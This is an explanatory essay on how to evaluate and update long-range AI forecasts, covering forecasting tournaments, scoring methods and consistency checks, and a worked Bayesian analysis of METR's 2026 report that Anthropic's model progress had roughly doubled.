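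Specialists had an edge in forecasting on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues take up Daniel Treisman's suggestion that the specialists' edge depends on how regular the causes are. A country needs the means to build a bomb and a strong enough reason to want one, and sanctions or allies may hold it back. A specialist can learn that short list and apply it to any country. Borders change for too many local reasons, and few people are experts on separatists in Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Spain at once. If causes are very regular, though, well-read outsiders will do as well as specialists. AGI forecasters don't know which case they are in, because nobody has yet watched AGI arrive and learned what it takes.

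The study gives the track-record argument some support, since the group with better 5-year scores on nuclear weapons also had better 25-year scores. But the support is limited because India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every nuclear success. Pakistan's 1998 tests count towards the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so the short and long scores partly measure the same event.

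The five-year scores would also have misled anyone who used them to choose a topic. At five years, the forecasters as a whole did no better than a "no change" rule on nuclear weapons (0.03 against 0.02) but clearly better on borders (0.06 against 0.10). By 25 years, they did much better than the rule on both. Only one of the 42 five-year nuclear questions had resolved yes, so forecasters had had almost no opportunity to show skill. Near-term questions about AGI have the same defect, because as long as they all resolve no, anyone who gives low probabilities scores well.

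Even a real difference in skill between forecasters may not help with the longest-range questions. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a lower chance than the others of nuclear war within 10 years (5% against 13%), and they scored better when no war came. But for the next 100 years the specialists gave 40% and the others 42%, so trusting only the specialists would barely change the forecast.

### A tournament on existential risk

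A larger study found much the same problem with forecasts about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have outcomes.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025. On climate technology, experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts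 may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected faster technical progress in general.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extension of the current trend, but the group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's.

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Counting only the most accurate participants would therefore leave the estimates of risk about the same. This doesn't show that accurate short-run forecasters are no better than others at long-range questions, since nobody knows the long-range answers yet.

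The study might also have missed a weak relationship. Accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck, and luck pulls a measured correlation towards zero. If the true correlation between skill and a participant's estimate of AI risk were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, the expected correlation would be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. A study of 169 people would miss a correlation of that size about half the time. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

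The tournament also gave participants four months to persuade one another, and hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views more freely when no embarrassing result is due soon. A more charitable explanation is that someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only above a certain level of ability has no reason to expect anything unusual until AI reaches that level. Either way, if people with opposite views of the long run agree about next year, next year's results can't show who is right about the long run.

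### Questions on which rival views disagree

An intermediate question is one that resolves fairly soon and to which people with rival long-range views expect different answers. Tetlock and colleagues recommend that opposing camps stake their reputations on such questions by writing down their probabilities beforehand. In their example, a dispute about forecasting itself, sceptics might give a 10% chance, and optimists a 50% chance, that a new study will show that expertise considerably improves forecasts more than 25 years ahead.

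The same numbers can show how informative a question about AI must be. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to two views of a milestone. The early view puts its chance of arriving by the end of 2040 at 80%, and the late view puts it at 20%, so her own forecast is 50%. She can ask one question that resolves in 2028, and its answer matters only as evidence about which view is right:

| Question | Chance of yes, early view | Chance of yes, late view | Her forecast after yes | Her forecast after no | Expected Brier score |
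|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 51% | 40% | 0.249 |
| B | 55% | 45% | 53% | 47% | 0.249 |
| C | 50% | 10% | 70% | 41% | 0.233 |
| D | 90% | 10% | 74% | 26% | 0.192 |

A yes to question C is five times as likely on the early view as on the other, so it raises her weight on the early view from 1/2 to 5/6, and her forecast becomes 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%. Before any question is answered, her expected Brier score is 0.25, and it would be 0.16 if she knew which view was right. Questions A and B improve the score by less than 0.001. Question C provides about a fifth of the possible improvement, and question D provides nearly two-thirds.

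To go from even odds to 90% confidence in one view, she needs evidence nine times as likely on that view as on the other. A yes to D is enough by itself. She would need 11 independent questions like B, all answered yes, because each yes is only 1.22 times as likely on the early view as on the other.

In the tournament, for example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no, which both groups think far more likely, would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The result will therefore very likely be almost no help in judging which group forecast better.

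This assumes that the nearer event is connected to the distant one. Zhang and colleagues found no such link between the dates researchers predicted for smaller milestones and the dates they predicted for HLMI, so many questions about smaller milestones may be no better than B.

The answer to one question can also mislead when a forecast depends on several steps. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people forecasting in 1997 whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other gives 90% and 20%. Both forecasts come to 18%. The regime survived, which alone makes the second forecaster look 4.5 times as credible as the first. But North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, which favours the first forecaster by the same factor, so the two end up equally credible.

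Someone still has to choose which questions to ask. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose measuring how informative a question is by asking top forecasters to predict one another's opinions of it. They acknowledge that what people learn this way may only help with planning one to five years ahead.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The same idea can be used to score forecasts without any outcomes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method of the same name, in which an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and wins a larger prize the closer she gets. She can't see the other group's forecasts, but she knows that its members are skilled and are working on the same problem, so her best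 guess at their answer is usually the answer she would reach herself by careful research.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another could settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. If each expects the others to copy 100 million from a quick search, nobody gains by doing the serious modelling that leads to 500 million. They suggest including at least one person whom everyone knows to be conscientious. The others then do best to be conscientious too, provided they believe that careful work leads to one answer.

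A forecaster may also leave out something she knows because she doubts that the other group knows it. Large groups that share information reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, asking them to forecast ten quantities at the end of that month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly split the participants into three groups. The first could win $100 for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. The groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, on a scale where lower is better. On this measure, the group rewarded for matching the panel was about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, but it did slightly worse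 on a second measure that covered each person's whole range of estimates.

The result suggests that reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort. It can't show that the method works for AGI, because the questions resolved within four weeks and the panel was more accurate than any of the three groups. The study therefore didn't test what happens when the panel is wrong.

A little algebra gives the answer. Let θ be the true value, and suppose that everyone in both groups has relied on evidence that is off by the same amount b. A forecaster who also makes a personal error e reports θ + b + e. In a large group the personal errors cancel out, so the other group's median is θ + b. Her distance from it is

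(θ + b + e) − (θ + b) = e.

Her real error is b + e, but her score doesn't include the shared part. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model has no term for shared error because they assume that each forecaster receives independent, unbiased information.

For example, suppose both groups expect AGI in 2045 because they have all read the same surveys, but it will arrive in 2033. A forecaster who says 2045 gets a perfect score, while one who says 2033 gets a very poor one. A forecaster who believes 2033 may not even report it, because in the model she balances her wish to be right against the prize for agreement. If the prize matters three times as much to her as being right, and she expects the others to say 2045, she will report 2042.

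Shared error of this kind is a real danger with AI forecasts. A participant in the 2022 tournament who gave AI a 60% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 would have seemed badly wrong next to the superforecasters' 2.3% until the month AI achieved it. Agreement with peers is also a poor test of a trend in forecasts. If a whole profession moves its dates earlier, everyone who moves with it keeps a good score, whether they are responding to evidence or following prevailing opinion.

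### Checking whether the probabilities fit together

Consistency checks require neither outcomes nor peers. A tester asks several logically related questions and sees whether the answers obey the rules of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten such checks. Four of them appear here with invented failures:

| Check | Rule | A forecaster who fails it |
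|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that a milestone arrives by 2040, 50% that it doesn't |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 40% by 2035, but 35% by 2040 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B given A, 30% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given E) and P(A given not-E), weighted by how likely E is | 50% if the next model is impressive, 10% if not, an 80% chance that it is, but 30% overall |

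People and models are never perfectly consistent, so it helps to measure how bad a failure is. Paleka and colleagues use the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, whatever happens. If she gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, their formula is

V = −2 × ln[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ].

When p + q = 1, the guaranteed profit is zero. For the forecaster who says 60% and 50%, V is about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a forecaster as failing. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but V is nearly six times as large, because small differences in probability near 0 and 1 change the betting odds greatly.

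The argument for these checks is that the same ability makes forecasts both consistent and accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this on language models from 2024, using events from the same year whose outcomes they knew. The more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores. For some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while others were of little use. When they adjusted a model's answers to agree with one another, the model improved on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate. So consistency may be a sign of a good forecaster, but not when the forecaster has been trained to pass the checks. It is also unclear whether a correlation found over a few months would hold over decades. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 further checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which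 may help to answer that.

The evidence from human forecasters is weaker. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether forecasters raised their probabilities correctly for longer periods. If the risk is constant, an event with probability f over five years has probability 1 − (1 − f)⁵ over 25 years. They say the nuclear specialists, who were more accurate, also came closer to this rule, but the difference between specialists and others was not significant in their regression (p = 0.31).

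Incoherence can even make a bad forecast more accurate. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within five years should give it a 97% chance within 25, assuming a constant rate. If she adjusts too little and says 60%, and about 60% of such events happen within 25 years, her insufficient adjustment has offset her initial overestimate.

A failed consistency check shows that something is wrong but not which answer to change. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' date for the full automation of labour was more than 60 years later than their date for HLMI, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. If the researchers considered both questions together, they would have to move HLMI much later, full automation much earlier, or both.

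A forecast can also pass every check and still be inaccurate, because the rules of probability constrain how beliefs fit together but not which beliefs to start from. Suppose that in January 2026 one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each year that it has not already arrived, and another gives it 10%. If both reason without error, the first puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 at 14% and the second at 79%. No trader could make a guaranteed profit by betting against either forecaster, but at least one of them must be wrong by at least 30 percentage points about the chance the evidence supports.

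## How far one new result should move a forecast

A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with one another without determining how far she should move them after a surprising result. Many AI forecasters faced this problem in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Within days, several well-known forecasters moved their forecast dates by years. Whether they went too far depends on what they believed beforehand and on how strongly the result favours one view of AI over another.

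### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a view are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is therefore odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the view is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 2.5 become 2.5/3.5 = 71%.

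How far a new result should shift a forecaster between two rival views depends only on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability one view gave the result divided by the probability the other gave it. If both views gave a result a 4% chance, it will surprise people on both sides, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so nobody should change their mind about which view is right.

### How people react to weak and strong evidence

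*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested how well people judge the strength of evidence. It used a version of a classic experiment in which someone draws a chip from one of two bags. Participants know the mix of colours in each bag and estimate how likely it is that the chip came from each one. If one bag is 60% red and the other 40% red, a red chip should raise the probability of the first bag from 50% to 60%. Earlier experiments had hardly ever used chips less informative than that. This study gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths, including very weak ones.

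People moved too far on weak signals and not far enough on strong ones. They treated the weakest as if they were twice as strong as they were. Augenblick and colleagues summarise the pattern with a formula in which strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The formula gives these answers for someone who starts at 50%:

| Correct probability after the signal | Probability implied by the formula |
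|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 83% |

Participants who scored lower on a reasoning test made larger errors in both directions, and practice reduced the errors. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern where more money was at stake, in over 5 million bets on a sports prediction market and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index. Nobody can observe the strength of each piece of news in a market, so they used the time left as a stand-in. Today's news is usually weak evidence about the index's value in three months but strong evidence about its value tomorrow. By the movement test, option prices moved too much when expiry was far away, and by about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks before expiry.

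Most AI news is weak evidence about a distant event, so forecasters who behave like these traders will revise their forecasts too much after an ordinary product launch. They may also revise too little after the rare result that justifies a large revision. The analogy is loose because participants in the experiment knew exactly how informative each chip was, whereas AI forecasters have to estimate how informative each piece of news is and often disagree about it.

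*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year tournament on world events. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while weaker ones tended to restate their first answer or make rare, large revisions. Small updates were partly a result of skill rather than a cause of it, because people whose first forecasts were good had less to correct. A forecaster who starts with a poor estimate therefore can't become accurate just by making smaller updates.

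### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR set out its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

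METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes scores for models that the company has not released. The estimate varies with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
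|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4 |

METR then guessed that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up came from researchers' use of AI, mostly as an assistant working under human direction. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other causes probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025.

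Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered them quickly and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor (Infobae).

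Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

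### The AI Futures Project's response

Five days later, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result: 80% of the 0.9 increase in METR's factor of 1.9 is 0.72, and adding that to 1 gives 1.72. In August, Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the group's boldest, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

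Before the report, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. All the group's forecasters now said that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They named METR's report as the largest single reason and supported the new date with several calculations:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
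| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

(Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.)

The last method applies Bayes' rule by simulation. The group runs the model with different settings to produce many possible futures, then discards those in which AI's contribution in November 2026 differs from METR's estimate. This is valid if the model is sound, but the remaining futures come from a small, extreme part of the original distribution, where the group had least reason to trust the details.

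One of those details can be checked now. In the median surviving future, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. OpenAI's staff, at least, still think they are better than AI at choosing promising research, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later. They say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any error would overturn the main conclusions. They have not settled why the original model was wrong.

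### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster is weighing two views of AI research. On the old view, AI helps researchers a little and SAR is probably years away. On the rival view, AI already speeds up research greatly and SAR is close. She gives the rival view a 20% chance of being right. She thinks a result like METR's had a 40% chance of appearing if the rival view is right and 4% if the old view is right. These numbers are invented, although the 4% echoes Kokotajlo's distribution.

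Her old odds on the rival view are 0.25, and the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.04 = 10. Multiplying them gives new odds of 2.5, so her probability for the rival view rises from 20% to 71%.

This takes the report at face value. She has not seen most of the evidence, so suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the report is uninformative, perhaps because the index is misleading or METR misread the confidential data. An uninformative report would have had a 10% chance of giving this result whichever view is right. The two chances become:

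rival view: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25

old view: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07

The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 3.6, and her probability for the rival view rises only to 47%. Doubt about the report removes nearly half of the increase, but her probability still more than doubles, even though the report has a 50% chance of being worthless.

Two people who agree about the report can end up far apart if they began with different views:

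| Rival view before the report | After, at face value | After, with an even chance that the report is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 16% |
| 20% | 71% | 47% |
| 50% | 91% | 78% |

Her forecast is the average of the two views' probabilities, weighted by her confidence in each view. Suppose SAR has a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under the rival view and a 15% chance under the old one. Her forecast was 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 15% = 25%. It rises to 51% if she takes the report at face value and to 39% if she has the doubts above. Both are large changes for one document, but only the first makes SAR more likely than not.

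A forecaster might stop short of even these figures, or she might overshoot them. If the formula from the chip experiment applied here, she would treat the likelihood ratio of 10 as about 5 and stop at 57% instead of 71%. But that formula describes people who knew how strong their evidence was, and someone who forgets to doubt the report could just as easily go too far.

### Counting the same evidence twice

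Forecasters can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent under each view being compared, and much of the evidence on Anthropic's speed-up does not meet that condition.

For instance, the technical document for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Because the two figures come from mostly the same scores, the forecaster needs the chance of the 1.7 *given* METR's 1.9. Once she knows the 1.9, she would expect the earlier figure to be about 1.7 on either view. If that had a 90% chance on the rival view and an 80% chance on the old one, the ratio is 1.125 and the rival view goes from 71% to only 74%. If she instead treats the two figures as independent, with a ratio of 10 each, her odds become 0.25 × 10 × 10 = 25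 and the rival view reaches 96%.

Anthropic's assessment of its own progress raises a similar problem. The company had set a threshold at which AI would double its rate of progress, and in August it judged that it was still below that. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, METR used Anthropic's private numbers to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed the threshold it had set. It based this partly on what it expects from its next models, which is new information, and partly on the current pace, which METR's report had already covered.

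The AI Futures Project's calculations are not independent of one another. The filtered model depends on METR's estimate, and another method extends Anthropic's figures on automation. If Anthropic's measurements exaggerate progress, several of the forecast dates would move later together. The agreement among those dates mainly indicates that the group's answer doesn't depend on one formula.

In another part of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues found the opposite mistake, with participants who received several signals reacting too little to the number of signals. A forecaster who treats every result as "more news about fast AI" will miss occasional independent evidence, such as data from a different company.

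### Did forecasters correct late or go too far?

Forecasters who changed their forecasts a lot did so because they had expected AI to speed up research only modestly by now, and the best-placed outside observers judged that it had done much more. Some also deferred to the confidential evidence. METR said this evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that the test scores were never the main basis for METR's conclusion (Rodriguez). Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

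Zvi agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks many people were making updates they should have made earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that AI was accelerating their work. He made only minor changes in November because he had already made the major ones. He also thinks some people went too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below.

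Suppose the September document warranted a likelihood ratio of 3, and METR's report warranted a further 3.3 for anyone who had already taken that document into account. A forecaster who updated on both as they appeared would go from 20% to 43% in September and to 71% in November. One who ignored the document would go from 20% to 71% in November. The second forecaster's November revision is almost twice as large, but both end at the same probability, so the size of a November revision can't show whether it went too far. Dated probabilities from September would show who updated late.

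Sceptics object first that there is too little to examine. Mother Jones quotes a critic of the intelligence explosion idea who thinks the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR's access also depends on the company's consent, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR's conclusion could still be right, but readers are weighing its judgement more than its data. This is why the worked example allows for the possibility that a report carries no information.

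Other sceptics accept the published scores and explain them differently. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he gets a speed-up factor of about 1.4 (Rodriguez). If AI accounts for 80% of that speed-up, its contribution is a factor of about 1.3, which would have surprised few people. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos plus progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits it quite well.

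*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers an explanation that may not involve AI assistance. The industry-wide speed-up of 2024 came when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models accounted for that speed-up. Anthropic's models didn't begin improving faster until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have reached the same improvement a year later.

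A late gain from reasoning models would make the result less surprising on the old view. If it raised the chance of such a report under that view from 4% to 20%, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and the probability of the rival view would rise from 20% to only 33%. According to Rodriguez, METR's reply to such explanations is that a single breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. Yet OpenAI's faster progress also lasted after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The dispute is therefore less about whether Anthropic sped up than about METR's 80% figure, and most of the reasoning behind that figure is confidential.

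Some checks have supported METR's result against the sceptics. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up under most of the alternative methods it tried. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to undermine the result when he used public data to compare Anthropic with its rivals, but he ended up convinced by it.

OpenAI's figures, published on 18 November, are more useful than another reading of the same chart because they come from a different company. OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is 17% faster, far less than double. The Russian report also describes a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, who said what they would give up for three months to keep their AI coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power.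 If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team at 60% strength with agents matches a full team without them, so the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Overall research would speed up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. These answers are opinions too, but they imply a much smaller gain than the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls.

Someone might reasonably give OpenAI's results a 30% chance if the rival view is right and a 60% chance if the old one is, which halves the odds of the rival view. The forecaster who had gone to 71% would fall back to 56%, and the one who had gone to 47% would fall back to 31%. Naam's workplace data, which he thinks fall far short of the forecasts, also lower the odds, though they partly overlap with OpenAI's.

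### Ryan Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made large revisions in both directions. In early 2025 he thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. He reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that this had not happened. The time horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than usual but without very large jumps. He moved his AGI timeline later.

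In 2026 he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 (Zvi). After METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong and called it a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

If an eight-hour horizon in August 2025 would have moved his dates earlier, its absence had to move them later, by conservation of expected evidence. The fact that the 2025 revision took him away from where he ended up doesn't make it a mistake. That revision was also based on how well public models did on METR's tasks, while the second was based mostly on how fast one company was improving.

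The size of the first revision is harder to judge, partly because METR later raised GPT-5's horizon from about 138 minutes to 214. This reduced the gap between GPT-5's horizon and eight hours from 1.8 doublings to 1.2, so a third of the original gap was measurement error. A forecaster in August 2025 could have allowed for an error of that size, just as a reader of METR's 2026 report should allow for revisions to the 1.9 figure.

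One reversal also can't show that Greenblatt overreacts in general, because two revisions give Nordhaus's test only a single pair to compare.

### When is a large revision an overreaction?

A coherent forecaster should occasionally make large revisions. In the worked example, taken at face value, the forecaster gave a result like METR's an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 11%. If it appeared, she would raise her probability for the rival view from 20% to 71%. If it did not, she would lower it to about 14%. Weighted by their chances, these moves average zero, as coherence requires, and the jump to 71% is the one she would have planned in advance. She would be overreacting only if she went beyond 71%, or if her inputs were unreasonable given what she knew.

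The later outcome can't show whether one forecaster overreacted. Even if she is exactly right to give the rival view a 71% chance, it will turn out to be false 29% of the time, and she will then look as if she panicked. The best evidence of overreaction would be that, across many such episodes, forecasters who moved sharply after a striking report tended to move part of the way back. A retreat by one forecaster would be more suspicious if nothing new had happened to justify it.

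New measurements can still show whether the evidence behind the November revisions was as good as it seemed. On METR's chart, Anthropic's recent models gain about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading. Dividing by METR's 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15. The competing explanations then predict different things:

| Explanation | Anthropic's gain over the next six months | What else should happen |
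|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump at Mythos | About 8 points | Scores return to the old rate everywhere |
| A jump plus somewhat faster progress | About 12 points | The new rate stays well below double |
| Late gains from reasoning models | 14 to 15 points | The rate stays steady and other companies do not speed up again |
| AI speeding up its own development | 15 points or more | The rate keeps rising, and other companies speed up as their agents improve |

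Anthropic's unreleased models are already strong evidence against the first row. The second and third will be hard to tell apart, because scores for what appear to be versions of the same model differ by 1.6 points or more. Six months of Anthropic's scores may not be enough to distinguish the third from the fourth, since both predict fast progress at first. Data from other companies would help more, and so would the evidence that Anthropic removed, if it were published. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, which could help if it contains new measurements but would add little if it only restates the same index.

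The AI Futures Project's forecast runs to the end of 2027. It assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, but the group has urgently called for such a slowdown. If companies or governments agree to one and SAR doesn't arrive, nobody will be able to score the forecast.
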